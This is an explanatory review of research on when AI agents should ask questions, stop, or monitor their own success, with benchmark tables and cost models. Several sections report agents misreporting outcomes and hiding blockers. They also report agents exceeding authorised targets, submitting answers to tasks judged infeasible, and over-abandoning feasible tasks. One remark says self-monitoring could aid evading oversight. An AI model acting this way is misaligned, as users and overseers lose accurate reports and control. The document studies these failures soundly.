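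The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It doesn't answer vague questions, and it gives only one answer when a question covers several blockers, whereas real colleagues are more forgiving. In a check against human labels, the language model also rejected about 9% of valid questions.

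Agents discover most blockers only while working. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests without access to the databases, its questions resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access. Contradictions were the least affected, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts, and the share of blockers it resolved by asking. The last two rows come from a later leaderboard, which doesn't include full-information results.

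| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | SQL blockers resolved | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Software blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
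| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 39% | 63% | – | 15% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 27% | 52% | – | 32% | 55% |

The drop is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so it can resolve most of the blockers and still fail most of the tasks. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be 36%, close to its actual 39.3%.

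Trinh and colleagues also chose tasks that are nearly impossible without asking, so the drop doesn't measure how often agents fail on ordinary requests. They give no results for human engineers, who might overlook some of these blockers too. GPT-5.5 resolved about twice as many of the software blockers as GPT-5.4. The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or later models.

### Scoring questions with Ask-F1

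An agent could resolve more blockers by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also measure how well it chooses its questions. Precision $P$ is the share of its questions that target a blocker, and recall $R$ is the share of blockers that it resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that asks three questions, two of which resolve different blockers, has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1/2 and an Ask-F1 of 0.57. An agent that resolves all four blockers but asks 20 questions, 16 of them irrelevant, has a precision of 1/5, a recall of 1 and an Ask-F1 of 0.33.

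The agent with the lower score is the only one that can pass. In the real results too, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower Ask-F1 than GPT-5.4 on software tasks (29.9% versus 35.6%), but it resolved more blockers and passed about seven times as many tasks. Ask-F1 sets a fixed balance between irritating people and leaving gaps, but the right balance depends on the stakes. Sixteen wasted questions may be acceptable if they lead to a correct change to a payment system.

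### Three ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and they describe a typical pattern for each developer's models.

The GPT models acted confidently on false beliefs. They asked only 1.0 to 1.8 questions per task, and being able to ask barely changed how they failed. In one case, GPT-5.4 needed a measure of "stable economic conditions". According to its background notes, the column "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, but the model wrote a query using that column anyway.

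Claude Opus 4.6 often detected that something was missing but didn't resolve it. It used up to five times as many tokens as other models while exploring, but often didn't take the decisive step.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per SQL task, and only 36% of them targeted a blocker. It stalled less often on these tasks when it could ask questions, but many of the actions it then took were wrong.

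These patterns seem less stable within model families than Trinh and colleagues believe. In their own results, Claude's questions were on target 54% of the time in SQL tasks and 26% in software tasks, and GPT-5.5 can no longer be described as rarely noticing gaps.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning, once on SQL tasks and once on software tasks. The agent earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the attempt, it also earned the share of blockers it had found. An agent that found three of four blockers and asked two irrelevant questions would earn 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45.

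This reward favours asking. With four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a question that doesn't subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%.

Precision, recall and the share of tasks passed all rose on 30 unseen tasks in each domain. Training on SQL also improved questions about software, and vice versa, though less than training in the same domain did. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, not just to apply rules for one domain.

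The rise in precision suggests that the model did not simply ask more questions. But every task in training and testing contained at least three blockers, so the model could also have learned that something is always missing. Adding tasks with nothing missing to the test would show whether it had learned to ask unnecessary questions.

### Requests from different users

In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), details go missing because of how different people phrase a request. A language model plays one of 44 users, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline, and rewrites a web task in that user's words. The rewritten request may omit a requirement, add one, or ask to see a draft first. The agent can ask up to five questions. Across nine models and 74 tasks, the average share of requirements met fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the users' wording.

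On tasks to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of the attempts with a user's wording, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%. These shares include attempts where the request left nothing out. On tasks that required an action, such as booking a stay, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in about half of the attempts.

Across all the models, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, but only 15% of them were about omissions. Some questions about stated requirements may have been sensible requests for confirmation, since agents asked far more often when the user wanted to review the work before anything was sent.

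Li and colleagues also required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the users' requests hardly changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%, but on action tasks with the original, complete wording it fell from 58.3% to 47.2% because the simulated user invented new conditions. In the main experiment, 78% of the user's answers added details that weren't in the task. When one agent asked which year was meant, the users answered 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024.

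This makes the experiment a poor test of how useful a well-aimed question would be, but it does show that a rule forcing agents to ask can't replace judgement. Asking too few questions also wasn't the main problem here. In 59.9% of the attempts that lost points, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned.

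### When should an agent ask?

A person who oversees several agents can't answer them all at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that pause at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

In the mathematical model, each agent is missing one detail that may or may not be in existing records. In each period, the agent can search for the detail or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to a person and carry on while it waits. The person is available with probability $a$ in each period and answers one question at a time.

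Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let $p$ be the chance that the records contain the detail, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if they do. After $k$ failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 2% for the sixth. An agent that has submitted its question and has no other work should keep searching while the person is unavailable, as long as

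$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for a search, $\eta$ the penalty for taking the person's time to answer, and $w$ the penalty for each period of delay. A successful search saves the amount in brackets, which covers the answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. If $\eta = w = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and the person is available half the time, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

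An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. If the same agent has one other task, it should ask at once and do that task if the person is free to answer. The person then has to answer 75% of the time, but the agent no longer wastes time waiting.

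Letting the agent withdraw a question when it finds the answer itself can have a similar effect. In another example, this lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. Asking few questions is therefore not a reliable sign of good judgement.

The best order for answering questions also depends on all the waiting tasks, and adding a third task can reverse the priority of the other two. Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating the agents accounts for this. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with simple rules such as always asking, or searching once before asking.

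The model assumes that an agent knows something is missing and can estimate whether the records contain it. HiL-Bench suggests that this assumption often fails. The model also excludes guessing, which many agents do in practice. OpenAI describes a policy that includes guessing. In the coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. The policy therefore depends on how well the agent judges which decisions are consequential.

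### How often agents ask in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

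Anthropic interprets the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The increase is weak evidence of good timing. A turn on a complex task probably has more steps, so even an agent that asked at random steps would ask in more of these turns.

The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to get missing passwords or access (12%), and to get approval (11%). People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked. Claude sorted the reasons into categories, and Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying conversations.

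### Recognising an impossible task

If nobody can answer an agent's questions, the right decision may be to stop. Trinh and colleagues also ran their tasks without the option to ask, which made nearly all of them impossible. An agent should then report what is missing and leave the task unfinished. Of the four models, only Claude Opus 4.6 ever said that a SQL task was infeasible, and it submitted an answer anyway. They found this mismatch between reasoning and action in nine of the 20 cases where they judged that Claude had pursued the wrong goal or fabricated something. In the software tasks, they found no model that said a task was infeasible. GPT-5.3-Codex resubmitted its work several times, even after a prompt to reconsider it.

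An agent that doesn't stop when it can't complete a task can do more damage than one that submits bad work. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But an agent that stays within its authorised targets may still fail to recognise that a task is impossible, and would then waste effort on permitted actions.

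### Running out of steps and stopping too early

An agent with a limited number of steps, tokens or minutes also has to save enough of them to finish the task. On HiL-Bench's SQL tasks, Claude had 40 tool-use failures when it could not ask questions. In 33 of them it never made the decisive call, and it typically used up its steps studying the database. When it could ask, it still never made the call in 21 of 30 such failures. The GPT-5 research agent that Garikaparthi and colleagues tested also managed its time badly, and Wu and colleagues' models often exceeded their limits on tool calls.

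None of these results shows whether the agents lost track of their budget or underestimated how much they still needed. To find out, experimenters could stop an agent partway and ask how many steps it has left in its budget and how many it needs to finish. The difference matters because a visible counter would help an agent that has lost track, but not one that underestimates the remaining work.

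Stopping too early is hard to measure because the user may want the agent to stop. In PersonaCUABench, 1,230 attempts scored lower with a user's wording than with the original wording. In 257 of these, the agent never took the final step, such as sending a message or making a booking. But in 138 of the 257, the user had asked for a draft, a review or the chance to finish the job personally. In one case, a simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent, MiniMax M3, stopped before sending it. The automatic check recorded a failure, but the user rated the result five out of five.

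That leaves 119 attempts, about 10% of the total, in which the agent stopped without such a request. In some of these, the agent may have been stuck or waiting for an answer rather than wrongly believing it had finished. Its final message can help distinguish these cases if the message is accurate.

### Unnoticed and unreported obstacles

Li and colleagues found that the final message often wasn't accurate. Among the attempts that lost points, it was inconsistent with the outcome in 45% of information tasks and 26% of action tasks. The rates varied widely between models:

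| Model | Information tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 36% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 28% |

These false reports misled the simulated users. When an action task failed, users believed it had been completed in 55% of attempts with an inaccurate message and 41% of those with an accurate one, excluding cases where the user had asked the agent to stop.

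An agent's false report may be an honest mistake, made because it didn't notice a problem, or the agent may have noticed the problem and left it out. In one attempt, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to book a trip for the wrong year, the passenger form failed, and the agent reported in its final message that checkout had been arranged. That message alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent overlooked the failed form or ignored it. Claude's infeasible SQL tasks are clearer, because Claude noted the problem in its reasoning before it submitted an answer.

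OpenAI's newest models show that reporting can get worse while other behaviour improves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

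Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models often noticed obstacles but didn't report them, though the instructions may also have prompted them to check their work more carefully and notice more. The record of an attempt can help distinguish these explanations. If a tool returned "file not found" and the agent then worked around the missing file, it had noticed the obstacle and failed to report it. If it carried on as though the file had loaded, it probably never noticed. The user gets a false picture of the work in both cases, but "deception" is a strong word for either, because an agent can omit an obstacle without aiming to mislead.

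## What choices must a designer of such an agent make?

If a model detects that a file is missing but doesn't report it, nobody can use that judgement. A designer can ask the model for such judgements, read them from its activations, or have another program make them. The designer must also choose how often to check, what to train the checker on, how far to trust it on new tasks, and how to test it. Most studies try one option at a time, so the options can only be compared roughly.

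### Who should make the judgement?

The acting model already has the full history in its context, and asking it to judge its chances of success adds only a line of output. But models usually overestimate their chances, and simply asking for a self-assessment can backfire. Liu and colleagues compared this approach with ToolGate, their outside check on tool calls, using an agent that answers questions about images.

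| Control on tool calls | Accuracy | Tokens used | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Agent reports whether a call is worthwhile | 60.0% | 126% | 5.88 |
| Instruction to use tools sparingly | 69.8% | 99% | 2.40 |
| ToolGate | 72.5% | 67% | 1.02 |

ToolGate had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on recorded attempts at similar tasks, while the agent had only a prompt. The comparison shows that prompting is a weak form of control, but a model trained to judge itself might do better.

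ToolGate reads only text. Before each tool call, a small language model turns the question, the record so far and the proposed call into 384 numbers. ToolGate adds nine simple features, such as which tool the agent chose and whether the agent has used that tool before. A weighted sum of all these values gives the probability that the call is worth making. If the probability is below 0.5, the program skips the call and sends the agent a fixed message.

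A version given only the tool's name reached 72.1% accuracy with 75% of the tokens. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from learning which tools seldom help on these tasks. A designer who finds the same pattern could start by removing those tools.

A probe on the model's activations also takes little computation to run, but it needs access to the model and may detect little more than a task's difficulty. A separate agent takes more computation but can reason about the work. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent with a separate layer for deciding what to do next made more reliable judgments of its work than could be drawn from the workers' own confidence. It also completed more tasks, though partly because it used more of its computing allowance.

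Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of metacognition that better self-monitoring could help a system evade oversight, which is an argument for keeping at least one check outside the acting model.

### Delegation in MetaCogAgent

An agent that doubts itself can also pass the task to another agent. Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, set up three copies of GPT-4 with instructions to specialise in reasoning, retrieval or coding. A dispatcher hands out tasks in rotation without looking at their content. Before starting, the agent states its confidence $c^v$ and looks up $c^p$, its past success rate on that type of task. Its score is

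$$c = 0.6\,c^v + 0.4\,c^p$$

If an agent scores below 0.5, the other two rate themselves and the one with the higher score takes over. If neither reaches 0.5, all three solve the task and vote. The threshold rises when an agent's confidence and success rate differ by more than 0.3. For example, an agent with a confidence of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.2 scores 0.56, but the gap raises its threshold to 0.62, so it hands the task over.

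MetaCogAgent was right on 82.4% of 700 tasks. A single GPT-4 agent scored 65.3%, AutoGen (a system in which agents confer) scored 73.7%, and a majority vote of the three agents scored 77.1%. MetaCogAgent's accuracy fell to 78.1% without stated confidence and to 79.2% without updates to the success rates. Combining an agent's stated confidence with its past success rates therefore seems better than using either alone.

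These results come from single runs with three agents built on the same model. MetaCogAgent also learned after every task whether its answer was right, which a deployed system often can't find out. Two of the reported figures conflict with others in the paper. Wang and Shu count 1,382 model calls, but 700 self-ratings and at least 700 solutions would require at least 1,400. They report a 13-point lead over AutoGen on tasks that mix skills, but their other results imply a lead of about 3 points.

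### How often should the agent check?

The cost of checking depends on the method as well as the number of checks. In an invented example, a task takes 50 steps at 2 cents each, so an attempt costs $1. A self-rating costs 0.05 cents. Sampling five alternative actions to see whether they agree costs 10 cents. Having a separate judge read the whole record so far costs 0.1 cents per past step. The task includes two high-stakes actions, a payment at step 31 and a message to a customer at step 50.

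| Type of check | Before every step | After steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 | Before the two costly actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 2.5 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Five sampled actions | $5.00 | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| Separate judge | $1.23 | 10 cents | 8 cents |

Running the judge before every step takes more compute than the work, because the judge rereads a growing record. In a 50-step task, it reads 0 + 1 + … + 49 = 1,225 past steps, and a task twice as long would require about four times as much reading. Sampling whole attempts is sometimes impossible because, as Lin and colleagues point out, repeating an attempt that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment.

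Frequent checks can catch trouble early, but the same estimate may correspond to different success rates at different stages of an attempt. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues compared models' stated chances of completing the task with their actual success rates. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B's were 30 points too high at first and 83 points too high at the end. A fixed threshold would therefore be most lenient late in an attempt, when most remaining attempts are failing. The step number alone predicted success much better than either model's estimate, with an AUROC of about 0.76 compared with 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama.

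Checking before a high-stakes action makes sense because the agent can still avoid the harm. A designer can also withhold permission for whole classes of irreversible action, which doesn't depend on good estimates at every step. But an agent that checks only before payments and messages could search empty cabinets until its budget runs out. A sensible compromise is to check every step with a signal that takes little compute, such as the step number or a probe, and to save the more compute-intensive judge for high-stakes actions and steps where the signal looks bad.

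### When does a monitor pay for itself?

A monitor that stops attempts it judges to be failing saves money, but it will also stop some that would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (2026) therefore evaluates monitors by cost per retained solve, which accounts for the price of monitoring and the successes lost.

With the same invented prices, 100 attempts cost $100. If 60 succeed, each success costs $1.67. Suppose the judge reads every attempt after step 20, which adds $2 in total, and each attempt it stops saves 60 cents. If it stops 20 failing attempts and three that would have succeeded, the total cost is $88.20 and each of the 57 remaining successes costs $1.55. If it wrongly stops 13 instead of three, the total falls further, to $82.20, but each of the 47 remaining successes costs $1.75, which is more than without the judge.

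A trained monitor also has to repay the cost of its training data. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which uses probes to stop hopeless attempts, gives the number of attempts needed to break even as

$$N_{\mathrm{BE}} = \frac{C_{\mathrm{data}}}{s\bar{C} - C_{\mathrm{mon}}}$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the one-time cost of collecting data and fitting the monitor, $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of an attempt, $s$ is the share of that cost the monitor saves, and $C_{\mathrm{mon}}$ is the cost of monitoring one attempt. If the better monitor in the example needed 300 labelled attempts at $1 each, it would break even after 300 / (0.138 − 0.02), or about 2,540 attempts. The formula leaves out the value of lost successes. A designer who replaces the model every few months may not run that many attempts before the monitor needs new data.

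### What should the judgement learn from?

Comparing an agent's actions with an expert's, as KnowSelf did, makes every step easy to label but marks good alternatives as errors. Labels based on final outcomes avoid this problem and need no expert. *StopLoss* learns from short stretches of actions and observations, together with whether the finished work passed verification. But an agent trained on outcomes may mostly learn which tasks are hard.

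The most relevant label for deciding whether to get help is the model's own success rate with and without it, since the decision rule compares the two. Measuring both rates takes extra runs, and Liu and colleagues had only one recorded continuation after each tool call. They instead labelled a call useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one and the attempt then succeeded. Under this label, a call that helped only several steps later would count as useless.

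In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) measured both rates during training. Their method, AKBE, has the model attempt each question several times with a search tool and several times without. If only attempts with the tool succeed, the model learns from the correct one with the fewest searches. If any attempt without the tool succeeds, the model learns from a correct answer that used no search. If every attempt fails, AKBE adds nothing to the ordinary reinforcement learning.

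Across seven sets of questions, AKBE raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 1.85 points over ordinary training and cut searches by 18%. A method that rewarded the model for searching less cut searches further, but its accuracy on questions that combine several facts was 41.3%, versus 46.8% for AKBE. This supports labeling individual questions over penalizing tool calls in general.

AKBE labels a question as not needing search if the model answers it correctly even once. With five attempts, a question that the model answers correctly 20% of the time has a 67% chance of receiving that label. A designer who cares about reliability should require a higher success rate.

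The success rate also has to come from a trustworthy check. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes models that learned from their own majority answers, with no outside check. Their performance improved at first, then deteriorated rapidly as training reinforced the wrong answers. Leaving the wrong majority answers out of training stabilised performance.

### Why do labels go stale?

A label such as "needs help" describes a particular model with particular tools. Training can make help unnecessary, as it probably did for many of KnowSelf's labelled steps. A better search engine raises the chance of success with help, and a broken one lowers it, while the model's unaided ability stays the same. A new underlying model changes the chance of success both with and without help.

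Because the model changes during training, AKBE measures it again on every batch of questions. Chen and colleagues also tried fixed labels from a model that had already finished ordinary training. With Qwen3-4B, these lowered average accuracy by only about 1.2 points, and the number of searches was similar. Labels from an untrained model would probably have become more outdated. *KARL* (2026), a method for teaching models when to abstain, reduces the computation needed for measurement by estimating what the model knows from answers that reinforcement learning generates anyway.

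After deployment, the simplest way to track changes in an agent's ability is to keep a running record of its results. MetaCogAgent moves an agent's recorded success rate a tenth of the way towards 1 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. If an update lowers the agent's true rate from 0.9 to 0.5, the record will on average still be 0.14 too high after ten tasks and 0.04 too high after 22. The record becomes accurate again quickly for common tasks, but the agent may take months to attempt 22 tasks of a rare type.

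When a monitor stops an attempt, nobody learns whether the attempt would have succeeded, so the designer lacks evidence for judging the monitor. Lin and colleagues recommend turning off such controls during evaluation or correcting for their effect. A designer could also let a random sample of flagged attempts continue where a failure would do no harm.

A few dozen labelled attempts may be enough to correct for an update that only shifts the agent's confidence up or down, but not for one that makes it worse at ranking attempts. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that rescaling stated confidence with only 25 labelled attempts improved calibration in about three quarters of their trials, and with 200 it almost always did. More labels didn't improve discrimination.

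### How far does the skill carry over?

A designer would like to train an agent's self-judgement once and use it for every task. The survey by Liu and colleagues found little research on whether models have one general ability to monitor themselves, but early evidence suggests that the quality of monitoring varies by subject. The survey also reports mixed results from training. In one study, fine-tuning a model to state its confidence carried over to other tasks only if the training included several tasks. In another, reinforcement learning brought broader gains. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) cites work in which models failed to predict how they would do on combinations of skills. An agent may therefore judge its search and coding abilities correctly but still misjudge a task that needs both.

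ToolGate generalized fairly well in a narrow test on two models from the same family, which used the same six tools. Even when trained only on questions from other datasets, it cut token use by about a third for both the 30-billion-parameter model and the 235-billion-parameter one. The larger model's tool calls fell from 1.34 to 0.20 per question without hurting its accuracy, so it evidently needed few of them, and skipping most calls regardless of the question would have worked nearly as well. Training on the same kinds of task as the test helped the smaller model but lowered the larger one's accuracy.

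The most useful signal can also change with the environment. In ALFWorld, the step number worked better than stated confidence. On HotpotQA, where attempts are much shorter, stated confidence ranked attempts slightly better, though the difference could be chance. A designer can probably reuse a method in a new setting but should choose the signal and threshold again using results from that setting.

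A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one has a similar problem. It gets into situations that the larger model would have avoided or handled, so confidence that was accurate for the larger model may be too high for the smaller one. Lin and colleagues found no study that had tested this for whole attempts.

### How can a test avoid rewarding mere caution?

A fair test must include tasks the agent should attempt, because otherwise an agent could avoid every task it can't do by refusing them all. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen and colleagues took feasible tasks and made versions that can't be completed. For example, an agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The obstacle is visible from the start in some versions, but in others the agent can discover it only by working on the task, which makes it reasonable to begin.

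One study scored judgement and action separately. On 64 blocked command-line tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 84.4% of cases. To pass the full test, it also had to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason, and it passed in only 40.6% of cases. Some of this gap may come from the agent failing to follow the procedure for abandoning a task.

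Chen and colleagues then used automated search to rewrite the agent's prompts and the program around it, without changing the model. One search rewarded only correct stopping, and another also rewarded solving feasible tasks. The last two columns come from feasible tasks that neither search had used.

| What the search rewarded | Blocked tasks passed, before and after | Feasible tasks solved | Feasible tasks abandoned |
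|---|---|---|---|
| Correct stopping | 45.3% → 93.8% | 55.6% | 4.4% |
| Correct stopping and solving | 53.1% → 76.6% | 63.7% | 0.7% |

A designer who tested only on blocked tasks would have picked the less useful agent. The damage was worse in a simulated shop, where the search for correct stopping cut success on new feasible tasks from 59.4% to 28.1% without increasing the number of new blocked tasks the agent passed.

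A test of self-awareness also has to record whether the agent or the surrounding program decided to abandon the task. In another condition, the program wrote all the notices that the agent was abandoning a task, and it did so correctly on 53 of the 64 blocked tasks. This result may satisfy a company that only wants the system to stop, but it is no evidence that the agent can judge for itself.

A designer can also tell judgement from habit by varying the penalty for calling a tool. In the earlier example of the decision rule, a call was worth up to 1.5, so the agent should call the tool when the penalty is 0.5 and work alone when it is 3. An agent that always calls the tool, or never does, will get one of these cases wrong.

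A designer can also check the agent's judgements by asking it to reconsider them. Chen and colleagues score the result as the share of wrong judgements that the agent corrects when challenged, minus the share of right ones that it abandons. An agent that corrects 30% of its wrong judgements and abandons 10% of its right ones scores 0.2. An agent that always backs down scores zero, as does one that never changes its mind.

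Confidence estimates also need a fair baseline. Lin and colleagues recommend a predictor that uses only the step number and the step limit. Including the attempt's final length would be unfair, because it isn't known while the agent is working. On HotpotQA, including it raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, since long attempts usually failed. If the estimates will decide when to stop or ask, the designer should also test the agent with those decisions switched on, because an accurate warning can still come too late to prevent a loss. This test should count the tasks completed, the money spent and the harm done.
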